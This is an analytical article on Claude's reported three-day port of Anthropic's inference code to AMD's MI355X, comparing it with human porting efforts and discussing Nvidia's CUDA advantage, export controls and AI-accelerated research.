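In late August 2025, AMD and the cloud company TensorWave asked Modular to demonstrate its software on the MI355X on 16 September. Nobody at Modular had access to one yet, so Sharpe and colleagues began by generating code for the chip on other machines and checking that the compiler chose the right instructions. They got access to the hardware on 1 September. Two weeks later, their software was up to 2.2 times as fast as AMD's own version of vLLM.

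Two engineers did the work in normal hours, and one was on holiday for part of it. Modular therefore counts the effort as 1.5 engineers for two weeks, or about 15 working days. The engineers made 20 small changes to the code. The result covered prompt processing and decode, and they tested it on several models, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

But Modular had already spent several years making its software portable. It says 99.9% of the code doesn't depend on the type of chip, and the main matrix-multiplication kernel is only about 500 lines long. The two weeks cover only the last step of a much longer project. Modular also had a commercial reason to emphasise its speed. Its figure of "up to 2.2 times" is its best result rather than a typical one.

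The account doesn't mention AI agents, so it is the closest of these cases to a purely human baseline, though the engineers may have used coding assistants. A small team could perhaps have moved Anthropic's software to the MI355X in weeks if it were as portable as Modular's, but six months is more plausible if the software relies throughout on kernels written for particular chips.

### From running to running fast

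Work on MiniMax M3 took longer, even though vLLM already ran on AMD's chips. vLLM (2026) announced a first working version on 12 June 2026, when the model came out. Engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM described the later tuning on 10 September. By then, with 32 users at once, each MI355X produced 3.1 times as many answer tokens a second as it had at first, and with 128 users, 2.1 times as many.

The median wait for the first word fell from 1.46 seconds to 0.67 with 32 users, and from 3.53 to 1.54 with 128. Most of that wait is prompt processing, unless requests are queueing. People who knew AMD's chips well therefore got less than half of the possible speed from their first version in prompt processing, the stage of inference that Anthropic's claim covers.

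vLLM's account thanks 26 people but doesn't say how much time each of them spent. It doesn't mention AI agents either, although agents probably did some of the work. One of the fixes it lists, which raised the score on a mathematics test from about 1% to 96% on older AMD chips, appears to be the key-value cache repair that Shan and colleagues had an agent write. Shan is also one of the 26 people thanked.

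SemiAnalysis reruns a public benchmark, InferenceX, as the software for each chip changes. The results show that a first version can be much slower than a later one. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that on 1 March 2026, the chip processed at most 348.5 tokens a second with Kimi K2.5, counting both prompts and answers. On 26 March the maximum was 2,687, or 7.7 times as high.

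Much of the gain came from one change to vLLM. AMD's fast attention kernel needed each chip to handle 16 of the parallel parts of Kimi's attention layer. Splitting the model across eight chips left only eight parts on each, so vLLM used a much slower general kernel. The fix repeats the eight parts to make 16, which wastes some arithmetic but allows the fast kernel to run. AMD was also tuning its 4-bit kernels at the time, and the best arrangement changed from eight chips to four. With eight chips on both dates, the gain was 4.7 times for 64 users and 12 times for four users.

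The 25 days are a poor measure of how long the engineering took. The engineers merged the fix on 6 March, but the result did not appear in the benchmark until 20 days later, after a new vLLM release and new settings. A company working on its own software can skip some of these steps, but it still has to review and test changes before using them.

Even after the fix, the MI355X reached only about 67% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, which processed 4,021 tokens a second per chip in a single machine. Nvidia's rack-sized GB200 systems were about five times as fast per chip as the MI355X. By July, AMD had about doubled the MI355X's March figure by using its own serving software and serving more users at once. AMD reports that the MI355X then beat a single B200 machine in tests with several different numbers of users. A team that stopped in March would have had a working service but missed that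 gain.

The Chinese model Qwen3.5 improved in a similar way. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026) compares measurements from 20 February, four days after the model's release, and 19 May. At a moderate 20 tokens a second for each user, throughput per chip rose 3.9-fold, from 1,259 to 4,861 tokens a second. The headline gain of up to 19 times applies at a higher answer speed, which the first version could barely reach. SemiAnalysis credits three of the main software changes to two AMD engineers, with a third reviewing them, but doesn't say whether they used agents.

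None of these teams needed six months to get a model running on the MI355X, but they all started with serving software that already worked on AMD's chips, while Anthropic had to port its own. The measurements also show that the time required depends heavily on what counts as finished. If Anthropic's 6 to 12 months includes the tuning that made these models several times faster, but Claude's three days ended at the first useful version, the comparison exaggerates how much time Claude saved.

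### A far larger job at Meta

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta and AMD trained Meta's recommendation models on the MI350X, an air-cooled relative of the MI355X with a lower power limit. These models help decide which posts and ads people see. One model can use thousands of different matrix sizes and many kernels of its own, so there is more to port than in a typical language model. Meta now trains such models on tens of thousands of MI350Xs.

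Meta already knew AMD's hardware well, having used its GPUs for inference since 2024 and deployed hundreds of thousands of them. AMD's translation tool could also convert most of Meta's CUDA code, but the converted models ran well below the speed the chips could support. Changes to kernels, libraries and the models made training up to 1.5 times as fast as after a direct port.

One problem was how the chip handles shared counters. A kernel checked millions of entries in a table, and every thread that found errors added them to a single total. Threads have to take turns doing this, and on the MI350X each update may also have to travel between the chip's eight chiplets. With errors in 10% of the entries, the kernel took 9.0 milliseconds. The engineers changed it so that each block of up to 1,024 threads first adds up its own errors in fast local memory, then updates the shared total once. The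 new version took 2.1 milliseconds. Both versions give the same answer, and the old one was reasonable for an Nvidia GPU.

AMD's library for communication between chips was at first about twice as slow as Nvidia's, and the engineers got it to within 10% to 15%. They also had to deal with chips that occasionally give wrong results without crashing. When a training step looks suspicious, Meta's software repeats it, compares the results from all the GPUs in the machine and takes the machine out of service if one GPU's result differs from the others.

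The MI350X eventually trained ten of Meta's production models at an average of 101% of the B200's speed, with individual models ranging from 82% to 130%. Matrix multiplication still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as on the B200, but faster custom kernels offset this in many of the models.

The paper doesn't report how long this took or how many of its authors worked on it full-time, so it can't confirm Anthropic's figure of 6 to 12 months. It does show why a complete port can take that long, even for a company with plenty of money, experienced engineers and AMD's help. Most of this work isn't needed to run prompt processing for one model.

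AI agents helped here as well, correcting the translated code until it compiled and writing substitutes for Nvidia libraries that had no AMD version. Meta also gave them written instructions for AMD-specific problems, including the one with shared counters. An agent found that problem in an attention kernel and rewrote the kernel, cutting its run time from 32 milliseconds to 14. Across dozens of kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say the agents came close to expert performance and cut development time by about a factor of ten.

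That factor is probably the best published comparison for Anthropic's claim, but it applies only to kernels, not to a whole port. If kernels were 80% of the job and took a tenth of the usual time, while everything else took as long as before, the whole job would be only 3.6 times as fast. A port done 60 times as fast would take less than 2% of the original time, so an agent would have to speed up almost every part of the work. In Brown's story, Claude started the machine as well as improving performance, so the gain could be larger than Meta's. Still, it would be remarkable if setup, debugging and integration sped up more than kernel writing, which suits agents especially well.

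### Where does 6 to 12 months come from?

Anthropic is in a better position than most companies to know how long it takes to port a model to a new kind of chip. In a 2025 announcement that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, Anthropic said it already used TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in the same announcement that Anthropic's teams had seen good results from TPUs for several years. Anthropic's engineers had therefore moved Claude between very different chips before they tried AMD's, and should have records of how long that took.

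Anthropic has not named the project or projects behind the figure. It hasn't said how many engineers worked on them, what counted as finished, or whether the time included waiting for machines. The range could be an average of earlier ports or an experienced manager's estimate.

The comparison also depends on which chips the earlier projects involved. The MI355X is much closer to an Nvidia GPU than TPUs and Trainium are, so if the 6 to 12 months comes from moving Claude to Trainium, for example, Anthropic's engineers might have needed less time for the MI355X even without an agent.

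They would also have learned from the earlier ports. The first move to a new kind of chip forces a company to separate the code that depends on the hardware from the code that doesn't. Whether people or agents do the next port, they can reuse the separated code and the tests for comparing chips.

The same optimisations often help several models. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M3 both have an "expert" that processes every token, and their serving software originally ran it separately from the experts the router selects. Engineers combined the two steps for Qwen3.5 in the spring, which raised throughput by 4.6% in one test. Doing the same for MiniMax M3 raised it by 5.6% to 30.2%, depending on the number of users. AMD's public code already contained many such improvements when Claude started on the MI355X, and an older estimate of how long people need would not account for them.

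Anthropic compared Claude with the "traditional approach", but engineers at Meta and AMD were already using agents for this kind of work in 2026. A company planning a port now would want to know how much faster Claude is than engineers who also have good tools. That speedup would be smaller than the speedup over the traditional approach.

### How many times faster?

In calendar time, three days is about 60 to 120 times as fast as six to 12 months. Downing's headline gives only the more impressive end of that range, "up to 12 months".

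The rest of the estimate assumes a share of the usual job for prompt processing on one model. If that share were a fifth, people would need about 36 to 73 days for the part that Claude did, and Claude would be 12 to 24 times as fast. The share could be larger than a fifth because prompt processing needs most of the same operations as decode. Claude would be 30 to 60 times as fast if the share were half, and 6 to 12 times as fast if it were a tenth.

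The table shows how other assumptions change the result. Every row after the first uses the one-fifth share. The effort and cost are based on an assumed team of 24 engineers doing the usual job, each working 21 days a month at $2,000 a day. Anthropic has published none of these figures.

| Measure | People | Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, whole job | 182–365 days | 3 days | 60–120 |
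| Calendar time, one fifth of the job | 36–73 days | 3 days | 12–24 |
| Same, if Claude's version needs two more weeks of tuning | 36–73 days | 17 days | 2–4 |
| Engineer-days | 600–1,200 | 3 | 200–400 |
| Cost, with $10,000 of tokens | $1.3–2.6 million | $23,000 | 55–115 |
| Cost, with $1 million of tokens | $1.3–2.6 million | $1.01 million | 1.3–2.6 |

Part of the agent's calendar advantage comes from longer hours rather than skill. An agent can work 168 hours a week, while an engineer works about 40, which accounts for a factor of about four. The longer hours help a company in a hurry, but a calendar ratio of 12 to 24 is only about 3 to 6 per hour worked.

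Claude looks much better when the work is measured in engineer-days, because this compares a large team with the single engineer whom Fierce Network and others describe. That engineer may have spent only a few hours on the task, which would raise the ratio further, but preparation could just as easily lower it. If two engineers had spent a month building tests for Claude to use, Anthropic's total would rise from 3 engineer-days to 45, and the ratio would fall to between 13 and 27.

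Modular's port took only about five times as many calendar days and engineer-days as Claude Mythos Preview's. Modular also got decode working and ran several models. Its engineers had software designed for porting to new hardware, but the size of the speedup still depends heavily on which port is used as the baseline.

Engineer-days don't include machine time, which replaces much of the human labour when an agent does the work. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* gives hourly prices per chip from $1.50 at the largest cloud companies to $2.10 for retail customers. Anthropic hasn't said how many chips its rack contained. If it had 64, three days would cost between $6,900 and $9,700.

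People also need test machines, and for longer. At the lowest price, the same rack would cost about $420,000 over six months. The table therefore includes the rack on both sides, counting a fifth of its cost for people. Even with that included, the engineers' pay makes up most of the human total.

The cost of tokens is harder to estimate. A single agent might need only a few thousand dollars' worth, but Anthropic hasn't said how many agents it used. Claude's work would be far cheaper than a team's if the tokens cost $10,000, but most of that saving would disappear if they cost $1 million. Even then, Anthropic would have the result weeks or months earlier.

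That time could be worth more than the engineers' pay. A company that has bought thousands of chips pays for them whether or not its models run on them. At $1.50 an hour, 10,000 idle MI355Xs cost $360,000 a day, so getting them into service a month earlier would be worth about $11 million. But to save that money, Anthropic would need all of its service's software running on those chips, and the three days covered only part of it.

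## Does this weaken Nvidia's software advantage?

Journalists and investors often call CUDA Nvidia's "moat", because it protects the company from rivals whose chips look just as good on paper. Downing sums up the threat from AI: if it can write the low-level code that ties models to Nvidia, CUDA matters less. The full argument has three steps:

1. Buyers stay with Nvidia partly because moving their software to other chips is slow and expensive.
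2. AI makes moving it quick and cheap.
3. Buyers can therefore choose chips by price and supply, so Nvidia has to cut its prices or lose sales.

Software keeps many buyers with Nvidia, and AI is making it easier to switch to other chips. But this weakens Nvidia's advantage mainly among a few very large companies, which already depended on CUDA less than most buyers.

### How much does software hold buyers back?

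According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft stopped buying AMD's GPUs after the MI300X because of poor software and unreliable memory, and skipped the next two models, including the MI355X. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* (August 2026) reports that Amazon's internal documents described CUDA as a major obstacle to selling its own accelerators. Porting also takes good kernel engineers, and WIRED's *CUDA Proves Nvidia Is a Software Company* (2026) says that there are very few of them and that many work for Nvidia.

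But the largest AI companies can hire such engineers, and did so before agents could write kernels. Five cloud companies account for about 60% of Nvidia's revenue. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that companies of that size write their own kernels anyway to get the last few per cent of speed. Huang replied that the cloud companies rent most of the GPUs they buy to customers, and that tens of thousands of AI companies choose Nvidia because its chips are available everywhere. Patel answered that the biggest of those customers are labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford to make different chips work.

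Neither of them said how much of the rented capacity goes to such labs. That share largely determines how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on CUDA.

AMD says CUDA is barely an obstacle any more. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs its data-centre GPU business, said in July 2026 that customers hardly mention it, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉* (2026). He said this is because they work with serving software such as vLLM and never touch the layers below. That's true of many companies, but those that still depend on CUDA are less likely to talk to AMD's sales team.

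### How cheap has moving become?

Agents have made correct kernels much easier to write, but getting fast ones to run together in a complete model still takes a lot of work. People in the industry disagree about how much that remaining work matters.

Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, says his team used agents to build CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about ten hours. Without figures for speed or accuracy, that software is hard to compare with what Nvidia has developed over two decades. In a more modest example, agents let Shan and colleagues' team of two or three engineers repair and speed up serving software for new models, which they say would have been impossible three to six months earlier. They conclude that agents help AMD make up for having fewer engineers than Nvidia.

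Bing Xu, who sold an earlier chip-software startup to Nvidia, told Business Insider that agents write code quickly but "verification is the biggest bottleneck". Chris Lattner, Modular's co-founder, called the hype "very overblown", saying that writing code is a small part of the job and tuning it for production is harder. Lattner has a business interest in this view, since Modular would lose customers if agents could port anything, but the tests of AI-written kernels support both of them. In the FastKernels study, only a fifth of the pairings of winning kernels with complete models ran correctly without changes.

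Companies that switch to AMD also have to port their software more than once. Claude spent its three days on the MI355X, but Anthropic's large order is for a newer chip, the MI455X, which Shan and colleagues say has a completely different instruction set. The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32 instead of 64 and has a new unit for copying tiles into local memory, so AMD's engineers have to write and test many kernels again. Nvidia's customers have less to redo this year because its new Rubin GPUs use nearly the same instructions as Blackwell.

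Agents could help AMD most with this repeated work. If a chipmaker releases a new chip every year and each port takes six months, customers can use the newest chip for only half a year before the next one comes out. A two-week port would take up only 4% of that year. CUDA code should also be easier to port to the MI455X than it was to the MI355X, because both changes above make the newer chip more like Nvidia's GPUs.

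### SemiAnalysis's view of AMD

Shan and colleagues once gave AMD no chance of catching up. By July 2026, partly because AMD's open code suits agents, they thought it had "a great chance of success" if it solved two problems.

AMD's own programmers and their agents are short of test GPUs. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs in July and planned to add 6,000 more GPUs later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimated that even then it would have less than a tenth of the capacity Nvidia keeps for internal development. AMD had also moved machines away from the team that runs its vLLM tests, and the team then missed its target of having 90% as many compulsory automatic checks as the CUDA version. Agents may therefore reduce Nvidia's advantage in engineers while making its advantage in test machines more important.

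The other problem, which better kernels won't help with, is manufacturing Helios, AMD's new rack. Up to 85% of the links between its GPUs and switches need extra chips to restore the signal, more than 550 in each rack. The connections also had reliability problems during early production.

### The agreement between AMD and Anthropic

On 22 July 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450-series GPUs in Helios racks. Companies measure very large orders by the electricity the systems use. The first gigawatt is due to start arriving in the first half of 2027. Tom Brown said in the announcement that Anthropic was preparing the capacity for both training and serving Claude. That is far more than Claude got working in three days.

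Anthropic and AMD also agreed to work together for several years on using Claude to tune AI software for AMD's GPUs and speed up ROCm's development. AMD will also use Claude widely in its own engineering. Claude's port of Anthropic's internal software helps only Anthropic, but improvements to ROCm could help everyone who uses AMD's chips.

The agreement is good evidence that Anthropic expects to be able to use AMD's chips on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic signed because of the three-day port. Anthropic was buying computing power wherever it could. The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and deploying 2 gigawatts* lists Anthropic's other suppliers as Google and Broadcom, Amazon, CoreWeave (which rents out Nvidia's GPUs) and SpaceX. Amazon's share alone is 5 gigawatts. Anthropic might therefore have ordered AMD's GPUs even if porting had taken its engineers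 six months.

Easier porting also doesn't increase the supply of chips. Patel noted in April that Nvidia had committed almost $100 billion to buying chip manufacturing, memory and packaging. AMD needs all of these too, and both companies rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huang said that supply shortages like these last two or three years at most. Until they end, a buyer who can use any chip may still have to take whatever is available.

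### What kernels don't replace

A company that leaves Nvidia also has to replace the connections between chips. Nvidia designs its own switches, and Shan and colleagues point out that the switches' capacity divides evenly among the 72 GPUs in a rack. AMD has to buy Broadcom's switches for Helios and leaves about 16% of their links unused. AMD also maintains its own version of Nvidia's communication library. When Nvidia was about to restructure the original library in 2025, it told SemiAnalysis that it wouldn't help AMD's team adapt.

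The software for using many machines together is also more mature on Nvidia's GPUs. Since early 2024, open-source programs running on those GPUs have been able to separate prompt processing from decode and spread a model's experts across machines. The first public instructions for doing both on AMD's GPUs came out in January 2026. In July, the public software for Helios still couldn't spread experts this way. Agents can write much of the missing code, but they need whole racks to test it on.

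Buyers also pay for a complete system that works soon after it arrives. The largest cloud companies put Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). That's about ten times as long as Claude's three days, but it includes getting whole racks ready to serve customers, while Claude's work covered only prompt processing for one model.

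Huang particularly emphasized trust. When a program fails, developers want to know whether the mistake is in their own code or in the "mountain of code underneath". Nvidia's software has bugs too, but so many people have used it that a new fault is more likely to be the developer's. Trust matters for agents too, because an agent that trusts a faulty library can waste hundreds of attempts rewriting a correct kernel.

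Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that the company also assigns an "insane" number of engineers to the leading AI labs, and that they often make a lab's software twice as fast. If AI agents can do the same work, the labs will need Nvidia's engineers less.

Some models also suit particular chips because of their design, which a port can't change. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the firm's founder, says that DeepSeek chose the shape of its model's experts to fit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and that Google's TPUs run the model poorly. Such a model may be slower on another chip even with perfect kernels. A lab that wants to use several makes of chip has to consider all of them when it designs the model.

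### Smaller developers

A startup or university usually has no spare rack for an agent to test on and no expert to judge the result. Mythos Preview was also available only to selected users. But a small company differs from Anthropic mainly in how much money each could save.

Suppose a company rents 16 Nvidia GPUs all year at $3 an hour each, and AMD's would do the same work for 20% less. Switching would save about $84,000 a year, which would pay an engineer for 42 days at $2,000 a day, so two months of porting and testing would use up the first year's savings. With 10,000 GPUs, the company would save about $53 million a year, enough to pay for a large team and many tokens. A cheaper agent makes switching worthwhile in more cases, but someone still has to check its work.

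Many small users, however, never write kernels. If they run a popular open model in vLLM, they can benefit from improvements that AMD's engineers and their agents have already made to the public software. For them, switching to AMD could soon mostly mean renting a different machine and testing the model's answers.

Switching from Nvidia is much harder for a company with its own CUDA code, or for a laboratory whose simulation program relies on Nvidia's specialised libraries. Few of these users have trusted tests ready for an agent. Huang named molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics and data processing as areas that Nvidia supports and AI-only chips do not. He also pointed out that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use and that every cloud company rents them out, so software written for CUDA runs almost anywhere.

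### Nvidia uses agents too

Nvidia responds that agents also improve CUDA. According to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), one of its vice-presidents told Business Insider that developers increasingly use CUDA's libraries, and that Nvidia uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more extensively. Nvidia also argued that the shift to inference and agents increases the need to tune hardware and software together. Huang had already told Patel in April that Nvidia uses "a ton of AI" to write its kernels.

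Both companies can use agents, but AMD may gain more, because a kernel can't run faster than its chip allows. Suppose Nvidia's kernel for some operation reaches 70% of its chip's peak speed and AMD's reaches 40%. Nvidia could then make its kernel at most 1.4 times as fast, and AMD could make its kernel at most 2.5 times as fast. The tests of AMD's own agent also showed large gains on weak kernels and small ones on kernels that experts had tuned.

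For new operations, though, neither company has a fast kernel yet. Nvidia usually has more test machines and better tools, so it can finish sooner. AI labs keep inventing new kinds of attention, so AMD could catch up on each old model and still be late for each new one. SemiAnalysis's benchmarks suggest this delay is getting shorter. AMD took months to approach Nvidia's speed on DeepSeek-R1 when the two stages ran on separate machines, but it was competitive on MiniMax M3 much sooner.

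### Better bargains, more AMD sales or the end of CUDA?

The evidence is quite different for three conclusions that people often treat as one: that a leading lab can bargain better, that AMD can sell more chips, and that CUDA no longer matters.

**A leading lab can very likely bargain better.** A supplier has to take a threat to leave more seriously if the customer can carry it out in weeks, and Anthropic already uses several makes of chip. But large buyers had bargaining power before Claude's port. AMD had offered OpenAI and Meta AMD shares as a reward for buying its GPUs. Shan and colleagues calculate that the shares could be worth up to 105% of what the two companies pay, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600.

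There is no public evidence that Nvidia has given Anthropic a discount because of the AMD work. Huang also argued that there is less to save than people think, since Nvidia's gross margin is about 70% and the companies that help design rival chips earn about 65%. At those margins, two chips that each cost $30 to make would sell for $100 and about $86. A 14% saving would still be worth billions to a company that buys chips by the gigawatt.

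AMD has signed large orders for its GPUs, but AI porting explains few of them. AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta cover 6 gigawatts each, and both came before its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's 2 gigawatts are a seventh of the three companies' total. Microsoft has also decided to buy AMD's GPUs again.

The buyers had other good reasons to order AMD's chips. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, compared with 288 for Nvidia's Rubin, and slightly higher memory bandwidth. The AMD shares were another reason for OpenAI and Meta. Agents make these orders less risky because they should make the chips useful sooner. But AMD still has to build the racks, and Shan and colleagues expect Nvidia to keep growing quickly even if AMD gains market share.

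The evidence that CUDA no longer matters is poor. Marshall Choy told Business Insider that CUDA is "no longer a factor" in inference, but his company, the Korean chipmaker Rebellions, sells competing chips. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, down from 75.0% in the previous quarter. If its costs hadn't changed, a price cut of less than 1% would account for that drop. In November, Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from about 70% to 75%.

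These figures don't show that CUDA is why customers buy from Nvidia. Demand is so high that almost any supplier of good accelerators can sell everything it makes, and many customers ordered long before agents could port much. A better test will come when chips are no longer scarce. If software still ties buyers to Nvidia, the company should be able to keep its high margins even then.

Kerravala argues that Nvidia's advantage comes from its systems, software and supply chain together. CUDA could therefore become much less important without Nvidia losing many customers.

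### Export controls

US export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Chinese companies can buy accelerators from Huawei and other domestic makers, but the software for these is less mature than CUDA, so easier porting would help them too. 凤凰网科技 reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said coding agents and TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels, have made AI software easier to develop. In the MetaInfer study, a small practical example, agents got models running on an accelerator from the Chinese company Hygon.

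Porting doesn't make the chips faster or more plentiful. Suppose a Chinese company has 100,000 accelerators and its software uses 20% of their peak speed. If agents raise that to 40%, the company gains as much as if it had bought another 100,000. It can double that figure at most once more, because no software can use more than 100% of peak speed. After that it needs more or better chips, and the limits on manufacturing make those hard to get.

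Huang thinks China can partly get around those limits. In the April interview, quoted in *YouTube Research* (2026), he said that Chinese companies have plenty of energy and can "gang up more chips", even if these come from an older 7-nanometre process. Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process. Using more chips makes the software harder to write, because it has to divide each model among more of them and handle more failures. There is the least evidence that agents can do this part of porting. Field tests of Huawei's accelerators also found silent numerical errors, which a company can miss even if its agents write kernels quickly.

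Huang wants to keep selling Nvidia's chips in China. According to a summary of the interview, also called *Jensen Huang*, he said it would be "horrible" for American technology leadership if DeepSeek's models ran first on Huawei's chips. That would also hurt Nvidia's sales, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was promoting the company's interests and is an unreliable narrator.

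Fast porting weakens arguments on both sides of the debate over selling Nvidia chips to China. If Chinese labs can move to Huawei's chips in days, refusing to sell them Nvidia chips hinders their software work less. But selling them Nvidia chips would do less to keep them dependent on American technology, since they could leave CUDA as soon as Huawei had enough good chips.

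## What does it say about AI speeding up AI research?

Claude's work on the MI355X is also an example of AI helping to build AI. Many people in the field expect a loop in which a model makes more chips usable, the chips run more experiments and larger training runs, and those produce a better model. If models come to design and train their successors by themselves, the loop becomes what researchers call recursive self-improvement.

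The three-day result is only partial evidence that Claude can help make new chips usable, because the software it wrote could process prompts for one model and couldn't train anything. The result isn't evidence that more computing power leads to better ideas, or that Claude could have had those ideas itself.

One turn of the loop also takes much longer than three days. Claude probably did the port before July 2026, but the first gigawatt of AMD GPUs that Anthropic ordered won't start arriving until the first half of 2027. Anthropic then has to install them, run experiments and train a model, which takes months.

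Anthropic is also exploring how much its models can help it design its own AI chips. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports this effort and says the company promoted these skills before its listing. A better design could provide more computing power for the same money or electricity, whereas a port only makes an existing chip useful. But manufacturers need months to make and test a new chip, and a design mistake can mean starting again. An in-house chip would also lack public software like AMD's, so Claude would have less to copy when writing the kernels.

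### The limit on speeding up one task

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, shows how much a whole job gains when one part of it becomes faster. If that part takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose porting makes up 5% of a lab's work and AI makes it 100 times as fast. Out of every 100 weeks of work, porting used to take five weeks and now takes about eight hours. The other 95 weeks are unchanged, so the lab is only about 5.2% faster overall. If porting took no time at all, the lab would be 5.3% faster. The lab's overall speed would therefore be about the same whether Claude's port was 12 times or 120 times as fast as a human one.

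A large overall speedup requires AI to help with many tasks. If AI sped up some tasks tenfold, those tasks would have to make up about 56% of the lab's work to double its overall speed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, gives an example of the law from inside the company. Once Claude was writing far more code, human review became the new bottleneck. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

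Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, the eightfold increase in code implies that researchers are getting more than twice as much done, though others at METR disagree. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if coding took half of everyone's time and each project also needs a fixed amount of other work, cutting coding time to zero could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. On those assumptions, an eightfold increase means that engineers now write more code per project, perhaps for things that weren't worth building before.

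### Chips that would otherwise stand idle

Amdahl's law treats porting as one task among many, but porting also affects the other tasks because they need the chips. If a lab has bought thousands of accelerators that its models can't use yet, finishing the port sooner gives all its researchers more computing power.

How much more depends on what the lab uses its chips for. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

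A hypothetical lab with a similar split runs 100,000 accelerators, of which 60,000 do research, 30,000 serve customers and 10,000 do other work. Prompt processing takes half of the computing power used for customers, or 15,000 chips' worth. The lab then receives 25,000 AMD chips of the same speed, and its engineers would need nine months to port everything to them.

If an agent ports only prompt processing, AMD's chips can take over that work and free 15,000 other chips for research. The remaining 10,000 AMD chips stay idle. If the agent ports everything, including training, research gains all 25,000.

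The example uses a simple model from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, to estimate how much more chips would speed up progress. In this model, computing power and researchers' labour count equally in the search for better methods, so progress rises with the square root of each. With 25% more chips, progress is about 12% faster.

| What the agent ports | Chips for research | Extra computing power | Faster progress | Head start after nine months |
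|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | | | |
| Prompt processing | 75,000 | 25% | 12% | 1 month |
| Everything | 85,000 | 42% | 19% | 1.7 months |

Even the narrow port is worth more than the 5% from Amdahl's law, so people who object that porting is a small part of a lab's work overlook a real benefit. But the benefit is temporary, because after nine months the engineers would have finished the port anyway. The lab then keeps a head start of about a month, and to stay ahead it has to do the same with each new kind of chip.

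The example also assumes that the chips would have stood idle, which is the weakest part of the argument. A lab can start porting before its order arrives, as Modular did when it generated code for the MI355X without having one. Anthropic announced its large AMD order in July 2026, at least five months before the first deliveries. If its engineers had early samples, they could have done much of a traditional port while they waited. A lab that expected a slow port might also have ordered chips it could already use, though chips are so scarce that it might not have found any.

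Agents can also increase usable computing power without new chips. If better kernels saved 10% of the computing Anthropic used for research in the first half of 2026, the saving would be worth more than $445 million. The gain would last as long as the company used those chips. But it would be hard to get, because Anthropic's engineers have tuned those kernels for years.

### Anthropic's training-code test

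The published test closest to the AMD work is one Anthropic repeats whenever it releases a model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, so the speedup doubled about every 2.7 months. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

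Brown's story is easier to believe because the same model did very well on a similar task only months before Brown described the weekend. One would expect a model that can find a 52-fold speedup to produce a graph that keeps rising for two days.

But the 52 figure is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic trains its real models. Anthropic warns in a footnote to its essay that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers shouldn't take it as a real-world training speedup. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, working on software that experts had already tuned, cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

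### Has research as a whole become faster?

A company could have impressive results on single tasks without progressing any faster overall. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether this was true of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

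METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate comes from an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

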